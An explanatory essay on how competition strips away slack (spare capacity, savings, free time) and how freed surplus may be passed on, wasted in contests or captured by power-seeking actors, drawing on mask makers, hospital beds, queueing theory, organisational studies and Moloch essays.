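# How competition erodes social slack and lets power-seeking actors capture resources

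## Slack, competition and power: the terms and the claim

Slack is the resources, time or freedom of action an actor has beyond what it needs to survive and keep its position. Examples include savings, an empty hospital bed, a free afternoon and a research budget not tied to a product. Slack absorbs shocks and lets actors do things that give no one a competitive advantage. The claim, which has roots in economics, political science and essays on AI risk, is that competition strips away slack and that actors who seek power end up with much of it.

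The American mask maker Prestige Ameritech has twice expanded production for a pandemic and then lost the orders. It raised output during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, and layoffs and financial losses followed, the public broadcaster GPB reported. When COVID-19 arrived, the firm's Mike Bowen added machines and more than tripled the workforce. After China lifted its export embargoes, six of the firm's machines went idle. WHYY's *U.S. companies shifted to make N95 respirators during COVID. Now, they’re struggling* reports that an N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters out fine particles, costs about 25 cents to make in China and can cost more than twice that in the United States.

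*N95, surgical mask production drops 90% in 2 years*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that American output of N95 and surgical masks fell by more than 90% between 2021 and 2023, and that about 70% of the mask companies started during the pandemic have closed. This happened even though the government had given $1.5 billion to companies building factories for protective gear.

Presumably no hospital wanted the country to run short of masks again. But a hospital that bought more expensive American masks would have paid alone for spare capacity that would benefit every hospital in the next emergency. Bowen complained that buyers want Chinese prices and still expect American factories to rescue them when Chinese supplies stop.

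### The terms

Six idle machines count as slack only if the firm can afford to keep them and stay in business. They are then a buffer, meaning slack that someone holds against a shock. If they are pushing the firm toward bankruptcy, they are only an expense it has not yet cut.

Social slack is a society's savings, spare capacity and free time, together with its tolerance for activity that brings no competitive advantage, such as amateur choirs or research with no foreseeable use. The total amount of slack can stay the same while most people lose theirs, if a few others gain what they lose.

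An invented example helps distinguish the economic terms. A firm sells ten million masks a year at 60 cents each, taking in $6 million. Materials, wages and an ordinary return on its capital come to $5 million. Keeping spare machines and a trained crew ready for an epidemic costs another $600,000, which leaves $400,000. The hospitals buying the masks would have paid up to 80 cents each.

Surplus is the value an activity creates beyond what it costs, whoever receives it. The masks are worth $8 million a year to the hospitals and cost $5.6 million to supply, so the annual surplus is $2.4 million. The hospitals get $2 million of that, because they pay 20 cents less per mask than they were willing to pay, and the firm gets the other $400,000.

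The firm's share is also its economic profit, which is revenue minus all costs, including what its resources would have earned in their next best use. The University of Toronto's *Economic profit* (1997) gives the example of old equipment that has almost no value in the accounts but would bring in a good income if the firm rented it out. Economists count that forgone income as a cost. A firm with zero economic profit therefore still earns what CORE Econ's *Glossary* calls normal profits, and it can carry on for years with nothing left over.

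Rent, in the economist's sense, is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. Workers, landowners and officials can all receive it. If the mask firm earns its $400,000 only because the law keeps other suppliers out, the money is a monopoly rent. CORE Econ separately defines political rent as the extra that someone receives through a privileged political position. Rent and slack often go together, but whether income is rent depends on why it is as high as it is, while whether it is slack depends on whether the recipient can spare it. A firm that spends its entire monopoly rent on lobbying to keep the monopoly has no slack.

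The mask firm's own slack is $1 million a year, because it could lose both the $600,000 and the $400,000 and still sell masks. Management scholars call slack that is tied up in operations, such as the spare machines, "absorbed" and slack that is free to spend, such as the cash, "unabsorbed". Suzuki argues that the two affect innovation differently.

Competitive pressure is the degree to which an actor loses resources or position by spending on anything other than winning. If nobody else can supply the mask for less than 60 cents, the firm is under little pressure and can keep its spare machines. If a rival offers the same mask for 50 cents, the firm may lose its customers by keeping them.

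Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, even when others object. CORE Econ adds that people usually exercise it by imposing or threatening sanctions. Money can buy power, but a rich recluse may have very little of it, and a poorly paid official may have a great deal. A power-seeking actor is a person, organisation, state or AI system that spends resources to increase its own power, whatever its further aims. This definition covers a reformer who builds a political machine to abolish poverty as well as a would-be dictator.

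### The claim as a chain of three steps

First, competition penalises slack. When the rival with the 50-cent mask appears, the firm has to match the price or lose its orders, so it scraps the spare machines, lets the crew go and gives up its economic profit.

Second, the freed surplus goes somewhere. In the example it amounts to $1 million a year: the $600,000 that the firm no longer spends on readiness and the $400,000 that it used to keep. There are three places for the money to end up:

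- Passed on to others. The price falls to 50 cents and the hospitals save the million. They may pass it on in turn to patients or insurers.
- Used up in the contest. A contest is a rivalry in which each side spends to raise its chance of a prize and does not get the spending back. Suppose the two firms hold the price at 60 cents and each puts its spare money into sales teams and lobbying, aimed at the same orders. If the efforts cancel out, both end the year with the market share they began with, and the money is gone.
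- Captured. Capture is the passing of surplus, or of an institution's decisions, into the control of one actor or a small group. A purchasing company that controls access to the hospitals could buy masks at 50 cents and go on charging 60.

Real cases mix these. A firm that sells below cost to drive out its rivals passes surplus on to customers now, hoping to capture more of it once the rivals are gone. With the real masks, the saving went first to the hospitals. Economists usually have this kind of gain to buyers in mind when they praise competition, but the country still lost most of its mask production.

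Third, power-seeking actors are well placed to take the resources that become available. They already work to gain position, and position helps determine who gets what. In *Power Consolidation in Groups*, the economist Freddie Papazyan (2025) models power as an asset that players accumulate and hand down, and that raises their probability of winning conflicts over public resources. New resources arrive in every period, so a player who wins early can enter the next conflict with better odds. Papazyan quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz on the same loop: "wealth begets power, which begets more wealth".

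Well-placed actors may still fail to gain power, however. They also compete with one another and may use up the resources they are fighting over, and laws or customs can stop people from using wealth to buy influence. Papazyan (2026) treats this as an open question, asking what allows "or indeed prevents" the concentration of power and resources in a few hands. The three steps also need not occur together. A society might lose all its spare capacity to price competition and pass all the savings on to consumers, which would leave it fragile without making anyone more powerful.

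Hospital beds show that the first step needs care too. *Uncertain Demand, The Structure of Hospital Costs* explains that hospitals keep standby beds because they cannot predict how many patients will come and don't want to turn people away. In the winter of 1957–58, that spare capacity let American hospitals absorb the worst flu outbreak since 1918, adding only a few beds even in hard-hit New York, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why the U.S. Doesn't Have Enough Hospital Beds*. By 1992, only about 65% of beds were in use, and Congress worried that the empty ones wasted money. Average occupancy rose from 63.9% between 2009 and 2019 to 75.3% in the year to April 2024, Healthcare Dive reports, and the researchers it cites attribute the rise to fewer beds. They expect a national shortage if occupancy reaches 85%.

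Government had a large part in this, although it looks like the mask story. Federal subsidies helped create the surplus of beds in the 1960s and 1970s. BNN Bloomberg dates the turn to 1983, when Congress changed how Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, pays hospitals. Twenty-eight states also require an agency's approval to build a new hospital or add to an old one. Fortune (2020) argues that such laws cripple competition and reduce access to care. If so, too little competition helped keep beds scarce, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the first step. Competition is one of several causes of lost slack, and a thin margin alone is not enough to identify the cause.

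### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the first step is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He names a kind of trap after Moloch, the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". In one example, rats arrive on an island full of food and have time to make art. They multiply until the island can feed no more of them. A sect that gives up art to forage longer then loses slightly fewer of its young, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander's general rule is that when competitors can sacrifice some other value for an advantage, those who do so prosper and those who refuse die out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, and the value is gone.

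One of the essay's human examples is families bidding for houses in good school districts. When every family sends a second parent out to work so it can bid more, each ends up with the same house as before and less time at home. Alexander's account ends with that lost time. The higher bids presumably went to whoever was selling houses and land, and the second step concerns where that money went. The essay offers little on this, because its traps are mostly ones in which everybody loses. Alexander discusses power as part of a remedy, writing that a single authority could stop the competition, at the risk of getting a Stalin.

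Alexander thinks four things can keep the race from running to its end: plentiful resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination between rivals. Nintil's reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that the essay is still too gloomy. It says Alexander seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and that assuming 95% instead is nearly enough for niceness to win. The objection is stronger for neighbours or colleagues, who can notice and reward restraint, than for a market where the buyer sees only the price of a mask.

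The word "slack" in this sense comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Alexander credits in Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020). In his essay "Slack" (2017), Mowshowitz defines it as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. People with slack have a margin for error. They can wait for a better offer, plan for the long term, or do the right thing when it puts them at a disadvantage. This definition describes a person's freedom rather than a quantity of spare resources, such as beds or dollars, but the two usually go together because a constraint binds when the resources run out.

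Mowshowitz also describes how people can lose slack without facing a rival, when others notice it and lay claim to it. Mowshowitz objects to the phrase "you can afford it", which treats any spare money or time as available for the asking. If nothing checks such claims, they work like a tax that rises toward 100%. People with spare money then hide it or hurry to spend it, and people with free time learn to look busy. In some circles, having any slack counts as disloyalty, so people make a point of showing they have none. This is closer to capture than anything in Alexander's rat story, since the claimant gets what the owner gives up. Mowshowitz gives no measurements, though, and calls the essay intentionally abstract. Mowshowitz's later *Moloch Hasn’t Won* returns to Alexander's traps and distinguishes perfect from imperfect competition.

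"Social slack" is still a loosely defined term. Research on organisations has long studied slack, and often defines it as the gap between an organisation's resources and the "payments required to maintain the coalition", meaning what it must pay to keep its members and backers. Mount, Ertug and colleagues (2024) review that research in *Reeling in the slack* and want to restore slack to a central place in it. Yet *Modeling Organizational Slack*, which tests a model on the financial data of 30 computer firms, calls slack a "fairly ambiguous construct". Slack is even harder to define and measure for a society, because nobody keeps accounts of free time or tolerance as companies do of their finances.

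No single theory covers the whole chain. Economics explains how competition drives economic profit toward zero, and the study of contests explains how rivals can use up a prize's value in competing for it. Political economy covers how existing power leads to more power. Writing on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them, deals with what happens when those who hold power no longer need everyone else's work. These literatures developed separately and use different evidence, so strong support for one link in the chain provides very little support for the next.

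## What slack does, and how much is enough

How much a society loses when it loses slack depends on what the slack was doing. Spare capacity can absorb a shock. Spare money and time can support experiments whose returns come late or never, and can let people pursue aims other than winning. Slack can also be waste, and some economists think much of it is.

### Absorbing shocks

Suppose a clinic never closes and has one doctor on duty. Patients arrive at random, and the doctor sees them in order of arrival. A consultation takes ten minutes on average, though some run much longer, so the doctor can see six patients an hour. If an average of 4.8 patients arrive each hour, the doctor is busy 80% of the time.

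Queueing theory has a formula for the average time a patient spends in the clinic, including both the wait and the consultation. Let u be the share of the time that the doctor is busy, and let T be the patient's average time in the clinic, measured in average consultation lengths. A new patient waits through one consultation for each person already there and then has their own, so T = N + 1, where N is the average number of people in the clinic. (This assumes that consultation times follow an exponential distribution, so the patient now with the doctor needs another full consultation on average, however long they have already been in there.) During an average consultation, u new patients arrive, and each stays for T, so N = uT. Substituting gives T = uT + 1, and therefore T = 1/(1 − u).

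| Doctor busy | Time in clinic, in consultations | Time in clinic | Doctor idle per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 50 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| 90% | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 95% | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 14 minutes |

A doctor who is busy 95% of the time has nothing to do for more than an hour a day, which would look like waste to an accountant. Raising that to 99% lets the doctor see about six more patients a day, but the average stay goes up fivefold. This is because the queue after a busy spell shrinks only if the doctor treats patients faster than new ones arrive, and at 99% the doctor is barely faster.

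If a surge brings 10% more patients, the clinic that was 80% busy becomes 88% busy, and its average stay rises from 50 minutes to 83. The clinic that was 95% busy gets more patients than its doctor can see, so its queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. The damage from cutting spare capacity can also take time to appear. At 99% busy, a queue that starts empty takes months to reach its average length, so a manager could report the savings long before anyone sees the full effect.

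The formula does not give a safe level of use for every service. Appointments smooth out arrivals, and size helps too. If two of these clinics merged into one that worked twice as fast, the average stay would halve at the same level of use. Other buffers work differently, such as bank capital, which absorbs losses rather than arrivals. But the clinic has the same problem as the hospitals that bought cheap masks. It saves on the doctor's pay while its patients do the waiting, so it has a financial incentive to run too full.

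Research on organisations took its usual definition of slack from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March. The definition includes even wages higher than workers would accept. In conventional theory, this slack is zero in equilibrium, but Cyert and March thought it kept firms stable, as Suzuki (2013) recounts in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*. It absorbs extra money in good years and stops people's expectations from rising too fast, and the firm can draw on it in bad years to meet its targets. So part of a company's buffer may be its employees' pay, some of which it takes back to absorb a shock.

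### Experiments that pay late or never

Alexander's 2020 essay on Slate Star Codex uses an imaginary planet of eyeless animals to make the argument for experiments. An eye there has three parts, which must evolve in order. Each part makes the animal eat 1% more, and none is useful without the other two. If the fittest always survive and the least fit always die, an animal with one part dies out, because it eats more than its rivals and still can't see. Under weaker competition, some of these animals survive by luck, and a descendant may eventually have all three parts. With no competition, a few sighted animals might appear by chance, but sight would not spread. Alexander concludes that animals evolve fastest somewhere between total competition and none.

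The argument depends on the early steps being useless. Alexander concedes that biologists believe each step toward the eye on Earth brought its own benefit, so competition could produce eyes there without slack. How widely the argument applies depends on how many worthwhile things are like the alien eye, and Alexander thinks a good deal of research is. A scientist who is reviewed every year does better with five fashionable papers than with the first third of a programme that may produce results in a decade.

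Xerox, one of the essay's examples, fits the argument. While it dominated photocopying, the company paid for a research centre, PARC, whose work included laser printing, Ethernet and the graphical user interface. This work cost money for years before there was much to sell. But Xerox was not the first company to bring a personal computer to market, and Alexander suspects that a lack of competition had made it slow.

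Other parts of the history fit less well. Alexander lists the mouse among PARC's inventions, but Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute built the first one in the 1960s, largely on government money, which provided slack without a monopoly. The Altair 8800, which opened the market for personal computers in 1975, came from MITS, a small firm with hardly any slack because a price war in pocket calculators had left it deep in debt. But MITS could buy a microprocessor off the shelf, so it was only a short step from a product it could sell. The case supports the view that slack is useful during the long early research and competition once a product is close. It is weak evidence of how often monopolies use their freedom to fund such research, because Xerox and Bell Labs, the essay's other example, are famous for having done so.

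A commenter on the Slate Star Codex essay, "phi," argued that people decide how to use their slack, whereas in the alien case it works through pure chance. A scientist who cares only about keeping the job will use a secure post to play video games, and a monopolist may buy a yacht. Slack helps research when it reaches someone who already wants to do it.

Some companies have tried giving employees a fixed amount of slack. MIT Sloan Management Review's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* describes 3M's decision in 1948 to let employees spend 15% of their paid time on side projects, a policy the company credits for the Post-it Note. Google credits its own 20% rule with Gmail, AdSense and Google Earth. That list somewhat overstates what the rule produced, since Google Earth grew out of software from Keyhole, which Google bought in 2004. Few firms, if any, have stuck with such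 schemes.

### What studies of firms have found

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (1996), in which the management scholars Nohria and Gulati surveyed 264 departments in two multinational corporations. They measured slack by asking managers how badly their department's output would suffer over the next year if it lost 10% of its staff's time or 10% of its budget. A department whose output would hardly suffer had a lot of slack.

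The relationship between slack and innovation was an inverted U, with departments in the middle innovating most. Nohria and Gulati explain that more slack allows more experiments but weakens discipline over which projects go ahead. Their companion article, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), attributes the decline at high levels of slack to complacency and lax controls.

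This resembles Alexander's middle ground, but the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. It comes from two companies and relies on managers' own estimates of what they could spare, which they have reason to understate if head office might read them. It also shows only a correlation, which could arise partly because a successful innovation can bring a department a bigger budget.

Later work supports the left side of the curve more firmly than the right. Among 437 manufacturers in *A reexamination of the organizational slack and innovation relationship*, those with low to moderately low slack of every type innovated least, and those with moderately high slack did better. *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance* examines profitability and sales growth in American firms instead of innovation. Most of the relationships it finds are curved,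 but the turning points lie mainly outside the range of slack the firms had, so a firm could seldom have found an optimum by looking at its peers. Within that range, more slack generally went with better or worse results, depending on the measure.

Carnes, Xu and colleagues (2019) pooled many such studies in a meta-analysis, *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*. They report that two earlier meta-analyses, one on innovation and one on performance, found generally positive effects of slack, but that individual studies have continued to conflict. They found that slack improves performance partly through competitive behaviour, because firms with resources to spare make more aggressive and more varied moves against their rivals. These moves may put rivals under more competitive pressure, so one company's slack can help to use up another's. This research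 is narrow, however, because it mostly tests whether slack helps a firm innovate, grow or make money, and a firm may want slack for other things.

### Room for other aims

Slack lets an organisation differ somewhat from what its market demands. According to 1970s research that Suzuki cites on how companies choose their structure, a company with enough slack can survive a poor fit with its circumstances, and its leaders' values then matter more than competitive requirements. For example, a family firm can keep its factory in the founder's home town, and a newspaper can keep a foreign correspondent whose reports few people read.

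Slack frees the people who have it to pursue whatever aims they hold, but it doesn't improve those aims. The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more pessimistic and thinks slack produces drift. In a company, managers have most of the discretion, so a large reserve may give the other members no more freedom than before. A society's slack may likewise leave most people no freer. Ten million people with a free afternoon each and one ruler with a full treasury all have slack, but the ruler can do very different things with it.

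Ease is another aim, and probably the most common one. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, observed that where competitive pressure is light, many people trade some output for less strain and better relations with their colleagues. He called this inefficiency, though an employee might call it a decent job. His article is still the place to start for the case against slack.

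### The case against slack

Economists had usually measured the harm of monopoly as a misallocation. The monopolist charges too much, so customers buy too little of the product and too much of other things. Measured this way, the harm was tiny, at 0.07% of American national income in one study that Leibenstein cites. The loss comes to only 1.5% even under deliberately high assumptions, with half of all output under monopoly, prices 20% too high, and customers buying 1.5% less for every 1% increase in price.

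These calculations assume that every firm gets as much as it can out of its workers and machines. Leibenstein called any shortfall X-inefficiency. Very little of it is enough to outweigh the loss from misallocation. If monopolies make up a third of the economy and X-inefficiency raises their costs by 0.3%, the waste is already 0.1% of income.

Leibenstein's examples suggested far more than that. Experts from the International Labour Organization had reorganised factories in Asia and the Middle East by changing the layout, the handling of materials or the method of pay, with no new capital. Unit labour costs often fell by more than 25%, and in an Israeli refrigerator plant they fell by 43%. For many years, workers at one Egyptian oil refinery had produced nearly twice as much as workers at another less than half a mile away. The less productive refinery began to catch up when new managers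 took over, with the same workforce. Some Pakistani factories went back to their old methods after the experts left. They knew the better way by then, so Leibenstein blamed a lack of pressure. He argued that competition or adversity makes managers look for savings, and that costs drift upward without that pressure.

Leibenstein called this evidence "spotty". It came from particular factories, which may not have been typical, and some of the gains involved extra inputs. He nevertheless wrote in a later note, *This Week's Citation Classic*, that X-inefficiency was up to 30 times as large as allocative inefficiency in some cases. That figure compares savings at individual plants with losses averaged over whole economies, so it does not measure how much slack a country wastes.

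But the 1966 article also describes a case where pressure on firms did not lead them to the cheapest way of working. Experiments during the First World War and later showed that cutting the working day from about ten hours to eight often raised total output, because tired workers had more accidents and stayed away more. Firms could have gained by giving their workers two free hours a day, but most didn't look into it, and it took unions and legislation to shorten the day.

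Leibenstein's article met what Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, calls a firestorm of criticism, led by George Stigler of the Chicago school. Stigler objected that Leibenstein never asked where the "inefficient" resources went. If workers take it easy, the firm makes fewer goods but its workers have a more pleasant day, so an economist who counts only the goods will see waste. Neither man settled the matter with data. In a letter about Perelman's article, Roger Frantz agrees that Stigler offered no evidence against X-inefficiency and Leibenstein had published no original studies of it.

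*Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* turns Stigler's objection into a test that counts spending as waste only if the firm could have had the same output and at least as much of every kind of slack for less money. Among 597 Danish manufacturers, an average of 98% of costs passed, which random spending would rarely match. Canadian bank branches' choices looked less rational than random ones would have. However, the test is lenient about what a firm's slack is for, so a director's panelled office can pass as useful if the firm got it at the lowest price.

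Economists who work on agency theory, which studies what happens when one person acts on another's behalf, see slack as money that managers control and shareholders struggle to monitor. According to Suzuki, they expect managers to spend it on nice offices, excess pay and acquisitions in unrelated businesses. Budgets and audits work poorly here because slack is meant to have no assigned purpose. Suzuki replies that managers have professional reputations to protect, and that shareholders don't always know better than managers how to run the firm. Both replies are reasonable, but neither includes a way for customers or workers to influence how managers spend the money.

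Enough slack therefore can't be defined as a fixed percentage. A clinic needs more when demand is erratic and waiting is dangerous, and a laboratory needs more when its early results will be worthless. *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* adds that waste depends on the composition of a firm's slack, so a firm with little slack can still be wasteful and one with a lot can have no waste. When a rival's lower price forces a firm to save money, its managers choose what to cut and have little reason to start with their own offices, so competition may remove useful slack as well as waste.

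## How competition selects against slack

A mask maker may decide to scrap its spare machines when a cheaper rival appears, but slack can also disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. If actors who spend little on anything except growth grow faster than the rest, they come to own most of the resources, even if nobody changes their habits. Economists call this selection, by analogy with biology. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace the argument to the 1950s, when Milton Friedman and others claimed that firms which act like profit maximisers gain the resources to expand, while the others lose theirs.

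### A model of reinvestment

Suppose two groups of investors earn the same return, r, on everything they own. The savers reinvest all of it. The spenders spend a share s of it on other things, such as concerts or longer weekends, and reinvest the rest. If returns compound continuously, the savers' wealth grows at the rate r and the spenders' at the rate r(1 − s). The ratio of the savers' wealth to the spenders' therefore grows as e^(rst), where t is the time in years and e is about 2.718.

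Suppose the savers start with 1% of all wealth, so the spenders have 99 times as much. The savers catch up when exp(r·s·t) reaches 99, which happens when r·s·t is about 4.6.

| Return per year | Years until savers own half, if spenders use 20% of their return | The same, if spenders use 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,149 | 4,595 |
| 5% | 460 | 1,838 |
| 20% | 115 | 460 |
| 100% | 23 | 92 |

Spenders who use a fifth of their income keep their majority for about 460 years at a return of 5%, but for only about 23 years at a return of 100%. No human economy has grown that fast, though one made of AI systems that copy themselves might.

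The growth rate affects how long this takes, but not how much total wealth must grow. If the spenders use 20%, total wealth must grow about 190 million-fold before the savers own half of it. When total wealth is a thousand times its starting level, the savers still have only about 5%. A real economy would probably run into physical limits, a war or a change in the law before the savers owned half.

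The spenders also get richer throughout. By the time they lose their majority, they own almost 100 million times what they started with, so they need not give up any concerts. Their smaller share starts to hurt them when they want something in fixed supply, such as land, because the savers can outbid them.

Blume and Easley study economies in which the total amount of goods has an upper limit. Each trader has a survival index, which rises with patience and falls as the trader's beliefs become less accurate. Consumption shrinks toward zero for any trader whose index is below the highest.

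For example, suppose one trader consumes 4% of her wealth each year and another consumes 5% of his. If they are equally well informed, the ratio of her consumption to his grows by about 1% a year, and eventually he has almost nothing. But suppose they also bet with each other each year on a fair coin toss, and she believes the coin lands heads 58% of the time. By Blume and Easley's formula, her bad bets now cost her more than her thrift gains her, and she is the one who eventually has almost nothing. Selection acts on all of an actor's traits together, so spending that improves its understanding of the world can pay for itself. In the reinvestment model, spenders who use 20% of their return keep up with the savers if they earn 6.25% instead of 5%.

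The advantage of thrift can be hard to see in practice. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that if all investors have the same preferences, those with false beliefs lose out in the long run, but that this selection is "excessively slow" at realistic parameter values. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are badly wrong can come to dominate the market.

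Selection can even favour firms that hold reserves. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm with uncertain earnings that goes bankrupt if its capital runs out. Each extra dollar kept in the firm earns less than the one before, so an owner who wants the most valuable stream of dividends lets capital build up to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Because the reserve never grows past that level, a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts the firm. By contrast, a firm that pays out less than it earns on average has a chance of lasting forever. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise profits. This result supports holding reserves, but gives little support to spending on a foreign correspondent or an amateur choir, which uses up money the firm could have kept.

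The London merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, tried to force his family to save. He left more than £600,000 besides his land and ordered the income to be accumulated until every child, grandchild and great-grandchild then living had died. By one estimate, the fortune would have passed £14 million. Litigation lasted until 1859, and after legal costs the heirs received little more than he had left. Parliament had meanwhile limited such schemes. *Legal background to trusts & estates*, a manual from the British tax authority HMRC, says the limits stop trustees from using accumulated income to hold extra property for longer than Parliament thinks appropriate. England and Wales abolished the limits in 2010 for new trusts other than charities.

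While savers are competing, they cannot spend their wealth without falling behind, so it is not slack by the definition used here. The model leaves out the possibility that winning savers get far enough ahead to choose to stop competing, which would give them more slack than anyone else.

### When numbers grow

Population growth removes slack in a different way. Suppose the island in Alexander's story about rats yields enough food for 1,000 rats. When there are only 100, each has ten times the food it needs. If well-fed rats raise more young than are needed to replace them, the population grows and each rat's share shrinks. At 1,000 rats, births just match deaths and no rat has food to spare. Doubling the food would help only until there were 2,000 rats. The economist Thomas Malthus described this trap in 1798, and it would occur even if all the rats were identical and friendly.

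Alexander's rats also give up art. Nintil points out that this is not part of Malthus's argument, which is about births and food. The art disappears through selection between rats who paint and rats who don't, which is much harsher on a full island than on an empty one. While there is food to spare, the painters can increase in number even though they have slightly fewer young than the others. Once the total population has stopped growing, any increase in the other rats means fewer painters.

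Human societies left the trap after the Industrial Revolution, when output grew faster than population, and birth rates later fell. In rich countries, women now have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population steady without immigration. The escape may not be permanent. Alexander repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people inclined to have large families pass on that inclination, so birth rates could eventually rise again. Cultural norms might prevent this, as Nintil notes, and among humans the change would take several generations, which leaves time to notice it.

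Mowshowitz doubts that even old societies were stable when people had nothing to spare. Such people stop maintaining infrastructure, defending norms and raising children properly, and the next shock brings their society down. The survivors then start again, presumably with more land each. This restores slack, but only after a famine or a war has killed the people who were competing for it.

### When buyers can switch

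Markets can select against slack much faster than reinvestment does. A firm whose masks cost 56 cents because it keeps spare machines may lose most of its customers to a rival charging 50 cents as soon as the next round of orders, rather than losing 1% of its position each year.

Mowshowitz's *Perfect Competition* (2019) describes the extreme case. A perfectly competitive market has many buyers and sellers, identical products and costs, full information, free transport, and nothing to stop firms from entering or leaving. If masks sell for 60 cents and cost 50 cents to make, including an ordinary return on capital, new firms enter until the price falls to 50 cents. Every firm must then use the cheapest method available and has no money for spare machines or wages above the going rate. Mowshowitz calls this a useful toy model that no real market fully matches.

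Mowshowitz writes that "you can't win" in perfect competition, but some markets are harsher still. In what he calls "super-perfect competition", firms sell similar products but cannot leave the market freely, so they keep producing too much at too low a price and can't break even.

Suppose a mask sells for 50 cents, of which 42 cents pays for materials and wages and 8 cents is the return on the machines. A glut pushes the price down to 45 cents. The owner would like to invest the money elsewhere, but nobody wants to buy the machines. Running them still brings in 3 cents a mask after materials and wages, while closing brings in nothing. So the factory stays open until the machines wear out, earning less than the owner could have earned elsewhere.

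Mowshowitz's examples are ride-hailing apps and, at some times in the past, airlines. Companies paid to enter these markets because each hoped to own a profitable market later, and too many had the same plan. Passengers get low fares in the meantime, but Mowshowitz warns that such a market often ends up with only a few sellers, who can raise prices again.

Mowshowitz also claims that perfect competition destroys all producer surplus, and that a world with only such markets would push wages down to subsistence. Several readers objected to both claims on standard economic grounds. Perfect competition removes only economic profit. Workers still receive wages, capital still earns an ordinary return, and a farmer with unusually good land keeps the extra income as rent. Customers also gain. When the price of a mask falls from 60 cents to 50, the hospitals' share of the surplus rises from $2 million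 a year to $3 million.

The objection about wages is stronger. Employers who compete for workers bid wages up, so wages fall to subsistence only if there is always another worker to hire. Mowshowitz assumes that labour can never run short, which in effect relies on Malthus's argument about population growth. *Perfect Competition* does, however, call a whole world of such markets an "incredibly strong and alien assumption".

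Brendan Long, commenting on Mowshowitz's next essay, *Imperfect Competition* (2019), applies the objection to a sweatshop in Alexander's essay. The owner can't raise wages because cheaper rivals would take his customers, but Long points out that if the workers owned the factory, they couldn't pay themselves more either. Under perfect competition they could move to any other trade, so if they stay, no trade pays better. Long argues that the world escaped that kind of poverty by producing more, without reducing competition. Mowshowitz replies that changing industries is often too expensive, which is why the super-perfect case matters.

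The economists are right about surplus, but the mask firm still loses its slack. The hospitals may keep some of their gain as slack, but society loses the firm's buffer unless somebody pays for another one.

### What slows selection down

Even identical goods don't always sell at one price. Mowshowitz found the same packet of Kerrygold butter at $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49 in three New York shops within a few blocks. People choose a supermarket partly because it is near, and they want to buy everything in one trip, so few compare the price of butter. At a farmers' market, the goods differ as well. Cider varies from batch to batch, regular customers trust particular stalls, and a farmer who likes plum tomatoes may grow them even when another crop would pay better. But Mowshowitz admits that most food shopping once worked like this and that supermarkets have since taken over.

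Firms do not gain slack just by offering variety. An Econlib article that defends variety against the ideal of perfect competition notes that firms selling differentiated products still earn no economic profit, because others can enter with their own products. Restaurants have different menus, yet Mowshowitz reports hearing that hardly anyone makes money running one, since many people open them for love and find them expensive to close. The few restaurants that nobody can imitate do have slack, and they often pass some of it on to their regulars by charging much less than they could.

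A barrier to entry can protect slack even when nobody puts that slack to good use. American law bans systematic car sales that bypass physical dealerships. Mowshowitz describes the haggling at dealerships as so unpleasant that many buyers knowingly lose hundreds of dollars to get it over with. The ban may well give dealers some slack at the buyers' expense.

The effect of competition also depends on how many things an actor has to be good at. *Moloch*, a response to Alexander, discusses whether a political campaign can win on appearance alone or needs at least some substance to satisfy another group of voters. If it needs both, competition over appearance can't eliminate substance entirely. An employer that has to attract customers, staff and investors is in a similar position if each group can go elsewhere.

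In Nautilus' *To Become a Better Investor Think Like Darwin*, the economist Andrew Lo argues that markets become efficient when the environment stays stable and selection has a long time to work. After a shortage or a new technology, a firm trimmed to suit last year's prices may struggle, while a rival with spare cash can adapt. Such shocks protect slack only if they come often enough, because a firm that keeps a reserve for a once-in-a-century epidemic may go bankrupt decades before it.

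Rivals can also agree to stop. Nintil discusses Alexander's example of a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but every farm's waste costs every farm $1, so none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If they all install one, each earns $700. A farmer who then disconnects his filter earns $999 while the others get $699, and soon they all disconnect theirs. Nintil's solution is a contract that takes effect only once all thousand farmers have signed, and that a court then enforces. Each farmer now chooses between earning nothing and earning $700. One farmer could still hold out for a bribe, and Nintil leaves it to the courts to decide whether he had a right to pollute. The arrangement works because one court has power over everyone who uses the lake. American hospitals and mask makers could sign a similar contract, but a foreign factory could still undercut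 them.

A merger can have the same effect. Nintil quotes PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel on the company's rivalry with Elon Musk's X.com, during which many employees worked 100-hour weeks. Thiel thinks this was probably counterproductive. In March 2000, the two companies agreed to merge on equal terms because they feared a financial crash more than each other. The new company survived the crash, but its customers had one fewer company to choose from.

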